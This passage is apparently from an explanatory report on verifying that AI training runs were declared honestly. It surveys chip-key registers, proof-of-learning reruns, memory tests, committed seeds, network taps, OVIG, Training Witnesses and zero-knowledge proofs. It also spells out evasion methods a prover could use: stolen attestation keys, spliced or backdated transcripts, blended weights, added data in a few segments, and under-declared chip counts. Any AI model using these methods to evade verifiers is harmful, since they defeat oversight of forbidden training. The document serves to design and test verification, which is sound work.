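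The limit holds only if the register includes the permanent processor identifiers as well as the PIIDs. Otherwise a prover could extract a server's key, reset the server, and register it again as a new machine. The prover would then have a stolen key for the old identity and a working server with the new one, and the verifier would count two servers instead of one. Intel's signed manifest exposes this because both PIIDs can be traced to the same processors.

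| Source of the signing key | Does the register lead the verifier to reject the evidence? |
|---|---|
| A processor that nobody registered | Yes |
| A listed server, before its latest factory reset | Yes, if the register has only the current PIID |
| A server that the prover has scrapped or sold | Yes, once someone removes the entry |
| A listed server that is still in place | No |

A prover may object that the register discloses how many chips the prover owns and which of them took part in each run. Bronk and colleagues warn that anyone who receives a PIID can use it to track a server. *Proof of Cloud* suggests a zero-knowledge proof that a machine is on a list, without disclosing which one. That is enough for a customer who only wants to know that a server is in an approved data centre. But a verifier of training has to count servers, and if it can't tell them apart, an attacker could use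 one stolen key to fake thousands of them, as was possible under EPID.

The bottom row of the table matters most for a prover that wants to hide forbidden work. The prover described earlier, which trained a forbidden model on 32,000 of its 100,000 known chips, would forge its evidence with keys from servers on the register. The certificates would be genuine, the PIIDs would match and the endorsements would be current. A register can't reveal the theft, because the stolen key has the same identity as the server it came from. Even an honest inspector who signed in January can't rule out that the prover extracted the key in March, unless seals and cameras would have shown that someone had opened the server.

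## 2021 to 2026: Checking the training record without trusting the chip's key

Someone with a stolen key can forge evidence that passes every check of signatures, certificates and endorsements, but the key doesn't help them carry out the training computation. Training is a long calculation that turns particular data and starting weights into particular final weights, and anyone with suitable chips can repeat part of it. A verifier can ask for the training transcript and rerun some of it to see whether it gives the declared results.

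### Rerunning segments of the record

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a scheme of this kind, partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The prover saves the weights at regular intervals, which developers commonly do anyway. It also records the settings and which data went into each step, and hashes the data so that it can't invent a suitable dataset later. To check the training between two consecutive saves, the verifier loads the earlier weights, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with the later weights.

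The two usually differ slightly even if the prover is honest, because chips round numbers and may add them up in different orders. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = |W′ − W₁| / average of |W′ − W₀| and |W₁ − W₀|

Here W₀ and W₁ are the saved weights at the start and end of the segment, W′ is the verifier's result, and the bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. An error near zero supports the record. An error of 1 or more means the declared training doesn't explain the change.

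Jia and colleagues rerun the segments in which the weights changed most, because honest training changes the weights in small steps and a forger who skips work tends to leave a large jump. They also test whether the starting weights look random. If the run started from an existing model, the prover needs a transcript for that model too, and so on back to random weights.

They aimed to make forgery take at least as much computation as honest training, which should deter someone who has stolen a model and wants to claim it. A state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. Under it, no forger with a feasible amount of computing power should be able to pass off a false dataset.

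### How many segments to rerun

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier reruns n segments chosen at random. If every rerun of a false segment exposes it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

The verifier has to choose the segments after the prover has committed to the whole transcript, for instance through an outside log. Otherwise the prover could do the real work only where it expects a check. For a run of 10,000 segments, the formula gives these chances:

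| False segments | 10 reruns | 100 reruns | 300 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

If the prover invented the whole record, almost any segment the verifier picks will fail the check. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya points out that the number of samples needed for a given level of confidence doesn't grow with the amount of computing being checked, though longer segments take more compute to rerun. Rerunning 100 of 10,000 segments takes about 1% of the compute used in the original training. For a run of 10^26 operations, that would occupy 1,000 chips for about a month at 40% utilisation.

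A prover could exploit the weakness in the bottom row by secretly training a model on forbidden data, then writing a transcript that begins with a permitted run, jumps to the secret model's weights, and continues with permitted training. Only the segment containing the jump is false. If the verifier reruns 100 of the 10,000 segments, it has a 1% chance of catching the jump. For a 95% chance, it would have to rerun 9,500 segments, which takes almost as much computation as repeating the whole run.

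### A cheap test for every segment

The verifier therefore needs a test for such joins that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. The simplest test measures how far the weights moved in each segment, since a jump between two unrelated models is usually far longer than an ordinary training step. A forger can disguise the jump by inserting a series of blends of the two models' weights, chosen so that accuracy seems to improve smoothly.

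Choi and colleagues found a second test that exposes these blends. A model that has just trained on a passage predicts it better than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades as training goes on. They measure the model's memory of a passage d as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where the loss is the model's prediction error with weights W. If the average loss on held-out text is 3.20 and the loss on a training passage is 3.05, the memory score is 0.15. In an honest transcript, the score for a segment's data jumps at the end of that segment and then slowly declines. Blended weights don't show the jump because no training on the declared data produced them. After a join, the model also has no memory of the data from before it.

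Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving the weights 18 times. When they joined two runs after the ninth save, memory of the earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. Testing 1% of each segment's data was enough, and they estimated that their new checks took 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest they tried, which had a billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training.

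The memory test can show that the prover used the declared data but not that it used nothing else, because the verifier has no copy of the secret data to test. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to single segments, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data from a collection of computer code. The memory test missed the additions, but the weights had moved unusually far in those segments, and rerunning them confirmed that data had been added. A prover that adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape both tests, which is a serious gap if the forbidden material is a small collection of biological data.

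### Spoofed transcripts

Researchers have spoofed published proof-of-learning schemes, mostly by exploiting choices that the schemes left to the prover. A forger could pick starting weights that passed the test for randomness but were already close to the final model. They could also construct data, or reorder existing data, so that ordinary training moved the weights where they wanted. Rerunning more segments would not expose the forgery, because every segment does follow from the one before.

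Choi and colleagues respond by taking these choices away. The prover hashes every item of its dataset, combines the hashes, and hashes the result together with a number r:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), r)

A public procedure turns the seed into both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the prover changes one bit of the data, it gets unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order. It can't design data to suit the weights the model will have at a certain step, because those weights depend on the finished dataset.

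This rules out the spoofs that Choi and colleagues knew about, but they describe their tests as heuristics, not a proof of security. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer attack that got past proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data and a third scheme in at least one setting each. The attack changed selected predictions of a model while leaving its overall performance nearly unchanged.

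An attack like that is most useful to someone who wants to tamper with a particular model. A prover that needs a cover story doesn't have to reach particular final weights, which gives it more freedom than the forgers in most of this research. But it does have to account for months of work by thousands of chips, and small hidden changes to a genuine run don't do that.

The seed also requires the whole dataset, or at least a large batch of it, to exist before training on it begins. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts and so generates its data during training. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning for many of their models' abilities, so the protocol leaves out an important part of current training.

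### A real run under a false description

With stolen keys alone, a prover could hide 69 million chip-hours of forbidden work by signing files. If the verifier also reruns segments, the prover needs a transcript of training that someone actually ran, unless it finds a new way to spoof the check. The prover's chips were being used for the forbidden model, so the training in the transcript must have happened at another time or on other chips, or involved less work than the prover claims.

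Suppose a company trained a permitted model in 2025 and spent the spring of 2026 training a forbidden one. It presents the 2025 transcript as the record of its spring work. Every segment reruns correctly, the memory scores look normal, and the seed matches the data. Only the date is false, and the company can use stolen keys to sign the false date.

The verifier can prevent this by choosing the number r itself and announcing it when the declared run begins. The starting weights would then depend on a number that hadn't been chosen in 2025. Choi and colleagues let the prover choose r, so their scheme would need this change. To rule out backdating, the prover would also have to send a hash of each set of saved weights to an outside log as soon as it saved them.

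A run that is real but smaller than declared is harder to expose. The prover could carry out a permitted run of 10^25 operations on 3,200 chips, declare that it used 32,000, and train the forbidden model on the other 28,800. The permitted run takes place at the right time, so the log is in order, and every segment is genuine. Re-execution confirms which calculation produced the weights, but not how many chips were used.

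In this example the verifier could still notice that the declared chips ran at about 4% of their peak speed. Rerunning a segment on similar hardware would show that the job can run ten times as fast, and the data centre would be drawing too much power for chips that were mostly idle. An exaggeration of 20% would be much harder to tell from ordinary inefficiency. Re-execution therefore leaves the existing uncertainty about utilisation in compute accounting.

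A prover with undeclared chips could use them to produce an honest transcript, but it would be simpler to do the forbidden work on them and forge nothing. With re-execution, producing a cover story takes about as much computing as the work it hides, which removes most of the benefit of stealing keys.

### Network taps and rival computers

Rerunning a segment requires the prover's data, weights and code, as well as suitable chips. Most provers won't give a rival their data, weights or code. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep these in the prover's data centre by rerunning sampled pieces of the training inside a CPU's TEE, which outputs only the verdict. Each piece covers a few layers of the model for a few training steps, so it fits in protected memory. This suits a cloud customer, but the verdict is authenticated with the CPU's attestation key, so a prover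 that has stolen the key can forge a report that every check succeeded. The paper treats attacks on TEEs as out of scope.

Cankaya's design doesn't require the two sides to trust any chip in common. It works in four stages:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the cables that lead in and out of a group of servers. They hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover keeps the traffic itself, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a description of the work that each part belongs to.
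3. The verifier picks hashes at random. The prover feeds the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre, where at least three small computer clusters rerun the work. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last.
4. The clusters' answers leave the room only if they agree.

Each side also checks the other's devices for cheating. A simple glass splitter copies everything the verifier's tap sends out, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets. Inside the sealed room, a small, simple computer gives a fast AI chip the inputs of a job but withholds the prover's declared answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it. The small computer then compares the chip's result with the declared answer.

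If every key in the prover's AI chips leaked, the verifier would still have hashes of the data that passed through the cables and a record of when it passed. The prover would have to account for that traffic by declaring work that reproduces it. It couldn't reuse an old transcript, because the traffic had to flow at the declared time. Cankaya treats signing keys and tamper-evident seals only as extra layers of defence.

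This approach relies on physical security instead of the chip's key. Guards, cameras or sensors have to ensure that nobody bypasses or replaces a tap, and that the servers don't communicate by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such hidden channels below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. The three clusters also need different suppliers and software, because a flaw common to all three would defeat the comparison.

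The draft's target is a cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has built the complete system. The design is also easier to apply to inference than to training. For inference, a few hundred chips can form a closed group, and the taps record mainly text going in and out. Training chips exchange huge amounts of data across a whole cluster. The verifier would have to either treat the cluster as one group and miss the exchanges inside it, or tap internal links so fast that it could probably record only random samples.

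### A committee that compares gradients

OVIG, the system by Su and colleagues, is for customers who pay a company to adapt an existing model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the training procedure. The company trains the model and commits its training record to a blockchain, and a committee then reruns randomly chosen intervals of the training.

The committee compares gradients, the corrections that training computes for each weight, because later operations can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It also looks at the whole distribution of differences, since a single distance can hide a large change to a few weights. The limits on these differences come from honest test runs on a range of GPUs. Every attack that Su and colleagues tried failed, even with 2,000 training steps between saved records. The limits rejected at most 1.1% of honest checks. Verification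 added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the test runs that set the limits.

OVIG doesn't use chip keys, so stolen keys don't affect it. It still supports the claim that the declared procedure leads from the published starting model to the committed result, within the permitted differences. The customer has to trust that most of the committee is honest and that whoever set the permitted differences did so honestly. OVIG also relies on a deposit that a cheater forfeits, which must exceed whatever the cheater could gain. That is workable in a commercial contract, but hardly for a state that wants a military advantage. The committee also sees the data it reruns, and OVIG doesn't cover training a model from scratch.

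### Training Witnesses

Under the scheme in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the verifier does not need to rerun anything. For every update to the model, a program on the trainer's own machine records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and of the optimiser's state (the running averages used to adjust training steps). After the trainer commits to an update, a random draw with a 1% chance decides whether the program repeats it. The program signs the records in a chain that anyone can check on an ordinary computer.

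The fingerprint multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random-looking numbers, because storing a full copy of the weights at every step would be far too slow. Liu and Sharma prove that any change the fingerprint misses must alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to find by repeating random updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. It reliably detected added data, which Choi and colleagues' memory test missed. But repeating a random 1% of updates would still catch a single false update only 1% of the time, so a verifier would want a separate test for joins here too.

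The chain doesn't depend on any secret in a chip. If it is sound, it shows that the declared updates, applied to the declared data, produced the final weights, even if every chip key has been stolen. It doesn't show how many chips the training used.

The new trust assumption is harder to accept. In the version Liu and Sharma measured, the recording program holds its own signing secrets, protected only by code that is deliberately hard to read. They assume the trainer can't imitate, extract or alter the program. This may be adequate for their main purpose, a public ranking of research models. But a prover that can extract keys from Intel's protected memory could probably also extract them from software on its own computer. The paper allows for a version that replaces the obscured program with a cryptographic proof of its behaviour, but the 19% figure doesn't apply to that version.

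### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Its security depends on mathematics, so the machine that produces it needs no secret key. But Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run this way would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, lowers the estimate to between 2 and 10%, because the prover proves only small samples. The prover commits to its dataset, starting weights and model design before training, and its GPUs hash selected intermediate results during training. When the verifier challenges a step, the prover reruns it on ordinary GPUs and proves that randomly chosen numbers in the result follow from the committed inputs. If at least 1% of the numbers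 in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them has a chance of about 10^−20 of missing the error.

Most of the estimated overhead comes from forcing GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, so that a rerun gives exactly the same result. This slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. The figure for a full-size run and the estimate of about 36 months to build a working prototype are both projections.

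Existing proofs are far from that scale. One system, zkDL, proves the training of networks with tens of millions of parameters, and another proved a single step of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. Both use whole-number arithmetic instead of the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has proved backpropagation, the part of training that computes the gradients, for even a million parameters. This seems to conflict with zkDL's results unless they mean proofs of the GPU's actual arithmetic. They call proving backpropagation their riskiest milestone, and they would have to redesign the protocol if they failed to reach it.

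Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the prover's cluster did the work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer who produces all the commitments could make them consistent for "phantom computations" that never ran on the cluster. They therefore add network taps. If every chip key leaked, the proofs would still establish that the sampled steps are correct, and the taps would tie those steps to real traffic. The verifier has to trust the proof software and the physical security of the taps. An early version would use network cards that sign their own records, which would bring back the problem of stolen keys. The researchers acknowledge that this version is weaker and want physical taps in the long run.

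### The case for evidence from the chip

Supporters of on-chip evidence can reply that all of these methods capture less than the chip can. Network taps miss the traffic between GPUs in the same server, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest TEEs on the GPU as one way to fill that gap. Sampling misses rare events that a chip could record by logging every step. A program in a TEE that hashes all its data would include the small collection of biological texts that re-execution is likely to miss. It can also record reinforcement learning, because it doesn't need the data in advance.

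On-chip evidence also takes less work to verify. The verifier can check thousands of signatures in moments, without a second cluster, a sealed room or access to anyone's secrets. The methods differ less in how much they slow the prover down. The slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured with Nvidia's protections is close to what OVIG added and below the highest figure for Training Witnesses. Current servers already have the hardware for on-chip evidence, whereas Cankaya's system is a draft and proofs for large models are years away.

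These advantages hold while the keys are secret. But a thief who has a key can invent a record of every step as easily as a record of a few, so the extra detail doesn't protect the verifier. Better hardware might help, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years.

Chip signatures and reruns fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to collect both. Suppose a prover adds forbidden data to 10 of 10,000 segments. A verifier that reruns 100 segments will probably miss it, but an intact chip running an approved program would record the data. If the prover instead steals the keys and invents all 10,000 segments, the signatures will be valid, but the first segment rerun will almost certainly not match the record.
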